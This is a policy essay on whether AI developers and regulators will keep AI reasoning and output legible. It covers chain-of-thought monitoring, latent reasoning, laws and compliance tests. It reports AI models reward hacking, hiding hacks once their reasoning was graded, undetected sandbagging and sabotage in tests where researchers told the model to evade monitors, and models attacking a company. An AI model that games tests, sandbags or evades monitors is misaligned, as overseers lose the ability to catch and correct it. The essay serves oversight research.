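In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so that

speed = capability − s,

and the fastest team wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much it hates losing to that rival.

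Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can let it win, which is worth s × (1 − e) on average, or overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking is the better option whenever s is greater than Δ ÷ e, so the leader can't choose more than that without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. If e is 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can increase when there are more teams or when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

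Their model assumes that safety only slows a team down, and leaves out the possibility that engineers work faster when they understand their system. It explains what happens when the tax is positive, but it isn't evidence that it is.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to whole societies. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, organizations that keep people involved lose ground to those that don't. People could then lose their influence gradually, without any AI trying to seize it. By the same reasoning, a company that waits for engineers to understand each design will fall behind one that uses designs nobody has read. This conclusion also holds only if the engineers cost the company more than they save it.

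### What developers get from readable reasoning

The best selfish reason for AI developers to keep a model's reasoning readable is that it helps them debug the model. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already monitors chains of thought to catch reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls this monitoring extremely important for studying how models behave outside the situations they were trained on (*An Alien Mind*, 2026).

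Legibility also helps after an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*).

Customers give developers less reason to keep a model's reasoning legible. According to Kahn, many businesses are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models, which pushes developers towards whatever is cheapest to run. Customers also can't check how readable the reasoning is when developers hide it, as OpenAI has done with raw chains of thought since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki explains that OpenAI did this mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good, and secondarily to stop competitors from training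 their own models on it. A company that buys AI-written code can inspect it, so customers can more easily insist on legible products than on legible reasoning.

Kahn notes that unreadable reasoning would also make a model harder to copy. But a developer can already get much of that protection by keeping the reasoning readable and hiding it from outsiders, so that its own staff can still read it.

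### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning is the best current test of the race argument because it offers developers more performance for their money but makes the text less readable. An ordinary language model runs each word through a fixed stack of layers, writes the next word, and then reads that word back in before continuing. Each pass allows only a limited number of steps, so the model has to write down long reasoning as it goes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on keeping reasoning readable, relies on this limit. The most harmful things an AI could do probably require long planning, which should therefore show up in the text.

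A latent reasoning model can skip the text. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes one such design, Coconut, which feeds the model's internal state straight back in as the next input:

written reasoning: internal state → word → next step

latent reasoning: internal state → next step

Coconut repeats this several times before writing its answer. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas an internal state may consist of thousands of numbers. According to *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, one state can hold several possible lines of reasoning at once.

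Looped models, a milder version, run some of their layers several times before writing each word. If a model has 60 layers and runs 40 of them three times, each word follows 20 + 3 × 40 = 140 layers of calculation instead of 60. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more calculation between words.

The reported gains vary a lot. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing. By Leike's measure, insisting on standard models would then mean a tax of 100 to 900%. A commenter on the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reads the paper on one recent looped model as showing a speed gain of only about 30%, which would make the tax far smaller. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its latent method outperformed written reasoning. Compared with strong earlier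 latent methods, it was 9.5% more accurate and its reasoning was 27.2% shorter.

Latent reasoning has a serious commercial weakness, though. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, has so far added little to latent models. The same kind of training made DeepSeek's R1-Zero far better at maths. If a developer switched to a fully latent design, the loss in ability might far outweigh the savings on computing.

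Adding more loops may not help either. According to a research summary in the forum post, loop counts fall as models grow, from an average of 32 in a model with 3.5 billion parameters to two in one with 20 billion. An AI wrote the summary, and the post's author mostly did not check it.

### Has a leading developer deployed it?

OpenAI has probably given up some legibility. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the company's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, but would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the technique was looping and that the claim came from an anonymous source. OpenAI disputes the report, according to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The company says Astra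 writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was not intentional.

Pachocki replied that Astra's depth of calculation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses loops. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra must still write down most of a long piece of reasoning and is far from doing all of it in internal numbers.

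A factor of two may still matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can handle tasks twice as long without writing anything down. If that held, doubling the depth would allow tasks about six times as long. The post's author has little confidence in the exact number and expects loops to help less than extra layers would.

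Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the post, worries that OpenAI may have built a way to adjust how much latent reasoning (reasoning not put into words) its models do, and that it keeps the amount low for now but could easily increase it. Outsiders can't tell whether this is so from a single statement about depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out a way to measure how much step-by-step latent reasoning a model can do, based on an earlier definition from Google DeepMind. Redwood wants companies to disclose how much latent reasoning their designs allow.

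Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. They are describing the middle case of the two-firm game, in which each developer keeps legibility only as long as its rivals do. That case is plausible because many of the people involved seem to want the same outcome. Researchers on both sides of the Astra dispute had helped write the 2025 position paper, along with colleagues from competing companies (TNW, 2026).

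The dispute also gives some idea of how much concern for reputation can influence a developer. Criticism led OpenAI's chief scientist to publish a figure for Astra's depth within about a day, but it did not stop the release two days after the report.

### Losing legibility without choosing to

Developers may lose readable reasoning even if none of them adopts a latent design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, so it seems to be better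 behaved even though it is harder to monitor.

Pachocki gives three reasons why reading chains of thought is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they are becoming much smarter even when they don't write any reasoning down.

The third reason is the hardest to avoid. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as they get better at predicting text, which is the main goal of their initial training. Some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning and AI-generated training data can give a model more control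 over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and calls on every leading developer to publish its own figures.

This trend threatens legibility more than looping does. A developer that refuses to add loops loses some efficiency. But to prevent its models from reasoning well without words, it might have to hold back the training that makes them better at nearly everything. In that case, it would gain much more from dropping legibility than the 2 in the example.

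The private benefit may shrink at the same time, because text that reveals less is less useful for debugging. If the benefit falls from 3 to 1, a developer that keeps legibility earns 11 instead of 12, or 6 instead of 7. Both developers would then drop it, even though neither cares less about safety than before.

Pachocki hopes to slow the decline, partly by training monitors that examine a model's internal numbers as well as its text. A developer could then still catch misbehavior, which would preserve some of the private benefit. But people would have to trust the monitor, because they couldn't interpret the data it examined.

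### What developers promise and what they do

Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong optimization pressure directly on chains of thought, meaning it tries not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI also promises to report monitorability results for future leading models, as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. That condition would let OpenAI stop reporting if monitoring became less useful, which is when outsiders would most want the results.

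OpenAI has mostly followed the policy, with one known lapse. It added monitorability results to its reports on four earlier models, released many of its tests for others to use, and disclosed Astra's decline. It also monitors all of Astra's work with outside tools for signs of misbehavior, which it says takes significant computing power. The lapse was accidentally grading some models' chains of thought during training. OpenAI investigated and concluded that this probably had little effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added.

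Google DeepMind has measured the damage that such grading can do, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, training put pressure on the model's thoughts. Signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a similar run where the thoughts were no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that grading a model's thoughts makes the model harder for its developer to debug, so developers have some self-interest in avoiding the practice.

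Anthropic also publishes some evidence about legibility, and its researchers helped write the 2025 position paper. But its Frontier Safety Roadmap had no goal for alignment when Cheng checked in November 2026. The roadmap covers only some of the company's priorities, so the missing goal is weak evidence of how Anthropic trains its models. According to draganover, both Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

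A comparable public promise from a leading Chinese laboratory is hard to find. DeepSeek's language reward for R1 put direct pressure on the chain of thought, though its purpose was to make the text easier to read. DeepSeek and Moonshot also release models that anyone can download and run, so outsiders can read the full reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking came first in Roytburg and colleagues' legibility test. A company without a policy may still produce readable reasoning, but its customers have no assurance that its next model's reasoning will also be readable.

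### Less time for testing

Reports about safety testing give more direct evidence of competitive pressure. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shortened the testing of its model GPT-4o to about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to look for dangerous abilities in OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

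Automated tests can do in an hour what once took people weeks, so the number of days spent is a poor measure of how thorough testing was. But automation helps less with the kind of discovery that took two months with GPT-4, because somebody first has to think of looking for the ability. As with the shuttle and the 737 MAX, a company can complete every required test on schedule and still understand its product less well than before.

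OpenAI has since added some checks that can delay its work. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests and spend a period in restricted use. The company also paused internal work that did not meet its new security and monitoring rules. OpenAI says it began tightening these controls after the attack on Hugging Face, when the behavior of its own models had already shown how much a missed problem could harm the company.

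## Which rules and agreements could keep AI work legible?

In the two-firm game, each developer could gain 2 by dropping legibility while its rival kept it. If the law makes both keep it, neither loses customers to the other, and they earn 10 each instead of 7.

This works only if inspectors can tell who is complying. Suppose they fine a developer that has dropped legibility with probability p. Their test also makes mistakes, so they fine a developer that has kept it with probability q. For a fine of F, keeping legibility is the better choice when

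(p − q) × F > 2.

If p is 30% and q is 10%, the fine has to be more than 10. If the test can't distinguish legible work from illegible work, p equals q and no fine is large enough, so the law would add costs without changing anyone's behavior.

A mandate that keeps AI work legible can still be a mistake, for example if it covers a script that a company will use for only a month.

### What the law already requires

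The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, education or credit assessment. Three of its articles are about understanding:

- *Article 13*: the maker must design the system so that the organization using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately.
- *Article 14*: the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay alert to relying on it too much, and override or stop it.
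- *Article 86*: a person whom a decision seriously affects can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

The rules don't require anyone to be able to trace how the system reached its output, so a black box with good instructions and a stop button might comply.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before they were due to start. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for stand-alone systems. For AI built into products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

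The status of Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation, is less clear. It is outside the chapter that contains most of the delayed duties, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, so the right may already exist. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are in that chapter.

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or say how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough.

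A lender that uses a scorecard can find its reasons for rejecting an applicant by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with those of people who barely passed. If those people typically got 20 points for income and the applicant got 8, income is probably a main reason. A black box has no such list of points. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify any. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) added that a lender can't tick a reason on the agency's sample form if that reason doesn't accurately describe the decision.

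The agency withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, but the circular only interpreted the regulation, so the duty to give reasons remained. Regulation B changed in July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, including the end of a test for unintentional discrimination, and none concerns the reasons for a refusal. In October, two community organizations sued over the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

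From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to tell customers when AI affects a decision about them, show them all the data it used in refusing a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Customers could check all of that data and still not know which figures led to the refusal.

American bank supervisors are more concerned with what the bank's own experts understand. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, recommends "effective challenge", in which people with enough expertise, independence and influence examine a model critically and can get it changed. They should know its assumptions and limits, but they don't have to trace its calculations. The guidance treats measures of interpretability and comparison with other models as options.

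The guidance is also voluntary. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can act if poorly managed models lead to unsafe practices or break the law. The guidance excludes generative AI, AI agents and ordinary software that involves no statistical or economic theory. It would therefore cover a credit-scoring model that an agent designed for a bank, but not the agent itself or a program the agent wrote to sort payments.

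In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents. The OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the harm a system could do rather than its sophistication, since a simple agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the US government's new term for AI, notes that the OCC recognizes in the framework that opacity can make outcomes harder to explain, but sets no enforceable standards.

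| Duty | Who should understand what | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover AI-made code or designs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Users and overseers: the system's output and limits | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the product is itself a high-risk AI system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear | Only if the product is itself a high-risk AI system |
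| Regulation B | Refused applicants: the main reasons | In force | It covers the credit decision, whoever wrote the program |
| Bank model guidance | Independent experts: the model's design and limits | In effect, but voluntary | Statistical models, but not ordinary software |

None of these duties would require anyone to understand the overnight order program, an evolved antenna or a radio chip. Lawmakers have mostly tried to protect people from unexplained decisions, which does little to help an engineer who has to repair an unreadable program.

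### Better models or more paperwork?

American lenders have used scorecards for decades. Regulation B gives them a good reason to, but it may not be why they do. On FICO's credit data, interpretable models predicted defaults about as well as black boxes, so lenders had little to gain from the more complicated models.

Researchers could learn more by comparing models within a single bank. The law requires the bank to give reasons when it refuses a loan. If the bank uses simpler models for these decisions than for choosing whom to send advertisements, that requirement may be the cause. Researchers would have to compare problems on which black boxes have a similar advantage over simpler models, because otherwise the difference might come from the difficulty of the problems.

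European experience suggests that people can have a right to an explanation for years without getting a useful one. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post, describes how a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had assessed her, did not adequately explain the result. In February 2025, after years of litigation, the EU's highest court ruled that such a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, showing the person how it used their data, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough.

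The same post cites a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and German researchers who showed that the most popular explanation methods can't reveal whether a decision was wrong. This is a reason to expect mere paperwork if rules let companies attach explanations to black boxes. However, one court case and a few critical papers aren't enough to show how most companies behave.

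### Voluntary agreements

The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to coordinate AI developers on legibility. It recommends that they measure how well monitors can use their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For example, a developer might choose an earlier version of a model if later training had made its reasoning harder to monitor.

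The paper covers models' reasoning but not the code or designs they produce. It also binds nobody, because its authors made recommendations as researchers and did not commit their employers to following them. More than a year later, the leading companies still define legibility differently, so none of them can easily verify that its rivals are keeping their models' work legible.

Mathematicians have addressed legible products more directly in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which was written by a working group of 16, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union and signed by more than 2,600 people. It states that a proof should help people understand why its conclusion is true, and that nobody should in principle need proprietary knowledge or equipment to follow one. It suggests that mathematical organizations might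 require a human description of the central arguments in any proof found by automated tools. It also asks mathematicians to consider whether protecting these values is worth a delay in results, which would be a legibility tax.

The IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* reports that Fields Medalist Peter Scholze welcomed the declaration because he sees human understanding as the goal of mathematical research. Journals could enforce such a requirement by refusing to publish proofs without a description, but they have much less influence over a company that wants publicity more than a journal article. Less than six months after the declaration, Alpöge released the Riemann proof without such a description.

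The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, has more powerful signatories but does not mention legibility. Its text, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), requires only regulation to be "understandable". Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, and that the signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk.

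The Call could still help keep AI work legible. The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating models, with results in a standard format. If they added a legibility test, each company could see whether its competitors were still passing. This matters most if each company keeps its AI work legible only as long as the others do.

### How could anyone test compliance?

Inspectors would have to test both whether people can judge the work and whether they can change it.

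To test judgment, they could plant faults in a random sample of a company's programs and give outside engineers a fixed time to find them. Suppose each company gets 20 planted faults, and engineers find on average 80% of them at a careful company and 60% at a careless one.

| Faults engineers must find | Chance that the careful company fails | Chance that the careless company fails |
|---|---|---|
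| 16 of 20 | 37% | 95% |
| 14 of 20 | 9% | 75% |

More careless companies fail with the stricter pass mark, but so do many careful ones. In the formula for fines, p − q is 0.58 with the stricter mark and 0.66 with the more lenient one, so the lenient mark gives companies a stronger reason to comply. Inspectors would also have to count false alarms, because an engineer who reports every line as faulty will find all 20 faults.

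A company could prepare for this test without making its work easier to understand. It might learn which kinds of fault the inspectors plant and train its AI to make those stand out. It might also split a program into hundreds of files that are each easy to follow, even though nobody can work out how they interact. Inspectors could respond by changing the faults every year and planting some that involve several files, such as the removal of the two-second pause that the warehouse's computer needs.

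To test whether people can change the work, inspectors could break a program, describe the failure to an engineer who has never seen the program, and time the repair. This is closer to what a company needs in an emergency. But some programs have to be complicated, so inspectors would have to base the time limit on repair times for programs that do similar jobs.

A dishonest company could submit a readable copy and run a different program. Inspectors would need to build the program from the submitted code themselves and check that it matches the one in use. They would also have to decide whether the engineer may use AI. An agent might make the repair while the engineer learns nothing, but a test without AI may involve a situation that rarely occurs. One compromise is to allow AI tools from other suppliers, then ask the engineer to predict what a further change would do.

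Explanations of decisions need a different test. If a lender gives low income as the reason for a refusal, an inspector can raise the income on the application and see whether the model approves it. This catches stated reasons that had no effect, but a lender can still pass while hiding a reason that mattered. Suppose an applicant needs 100 points and has 80, after losing 30 for income and 40 for address. Restoring the points for either one would get the loan approved, so a notice that mentions only income passes the test, even though address counted for more. The inspector also has to vary the factors the notice doesn't mention.

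A test of a model's reasoning is probably the easiest to game, because a developer can train the model on it. Google DeepMind's small experiment showed that such training can make a model hide its cheating. Inspectors would need to keep some tests secret and look at how the developer trained the model.

That requires the developer's cooperation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of governing AI models in use, including monitoring their chains of thought. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but none of the 20 would be adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model and wanted to evade them.

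### Small firms, foreign rivals and outdated rules

Testing costs about the same for a large company as for a small one. A yearly test that costs $50,000 would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $50 million and 10% at one that earns $500,000. American supervisors partly address this in their bank guidance, which they expect to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But size is a poor guide to danger in software, because a firm with five employees can write code that runs in thousands of hospitals. A better exemption would cover programs that can do little harm, whoever makes them.

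One objection is that companies in countries without the rule would save the cost of complying. A government can prevent this advantage in its own market by applying the rule to everything sold there, including imports, as the EU does with the AI Act. It can't protect its exporters this way, or stop a foreign laboratory from using unreadable designs in its own research. Because the United States and China are both outside the Paris Call, the objection is serious where the private tax is large. Where legibility saves companies as much as it costs them, they gain nothing by avoiding the rule.

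A rule can also become obsolete. If lawmakers required every model to write out its reasoning in plain language, and researchers later learned to read a model's internal numbers reliably, developers would still have to produce text that nobody needed. Updating rules takes time. The American bank guidance of 2011 lasted 15 years, and its replacement leaves out generative AI and agents because they are changing so fast. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for information about how banks use them.

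Lawmakers can avoid some of this by specifying the result instead of the method. For example, a rule could require that an outside engineer be able to repair a typical fault within a day using any independent tool. Better tools would then make the rule cheaper to follow. But a requirement that is too general is hard to enforce. Article 13 requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent". That wording may never go out of date, but a company can't know in advance whether a court will find its system transparent enough.

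### Paying for the damage instead

Liability rules don't require a definition of legibility. A company can build whatever it likes, but it has to compensate people for the harm it causes. In the first version of the overnight order program, the company saved 6 by choosing unreadable code, and its customers lost 9 from outages. If it had to pay them the full 9, the readable program would be cheaper for the company too.

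But compensation is rarely complete. If customers recover only half of their losses on average, the company pays 4.5 and still does better with the unreadable program. Customers would have to recover at least two-thirds to change its decision. A small firm may also go bankrupt before it has paid for a major disaster. If the law required the firm to have insurance, the insurer would pay instead, which would give it a reason to test how quickly people could repair the firm's programs.

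Unreadable code can make it harder for customers to get compensation. They usually have to prove that the program was faulty and that the fault caused their loss, which is difficult if nobody can explain what the program did. A company might therefore reduce its legal bills by making its software harder to understand.

Courts can reverse that incentive by presuming that a product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, requires this in some cases. It treats software as a product, and a court must presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company that understands its program has a much better chance of rebutting the presumption. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

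It covers injuries, property damage and lost data, but only for private individuals, and it excludes purely financial losses. A shop that loses a day's sales because the order program failed would get nothing. In the Paris Call, governments recognized the need for clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but did not say what those rules should be. Until such rules exist, the shop's best protection is its contract. If the order company agrees to pay for outages, it has a reason to choose the program that its engineers can fix.
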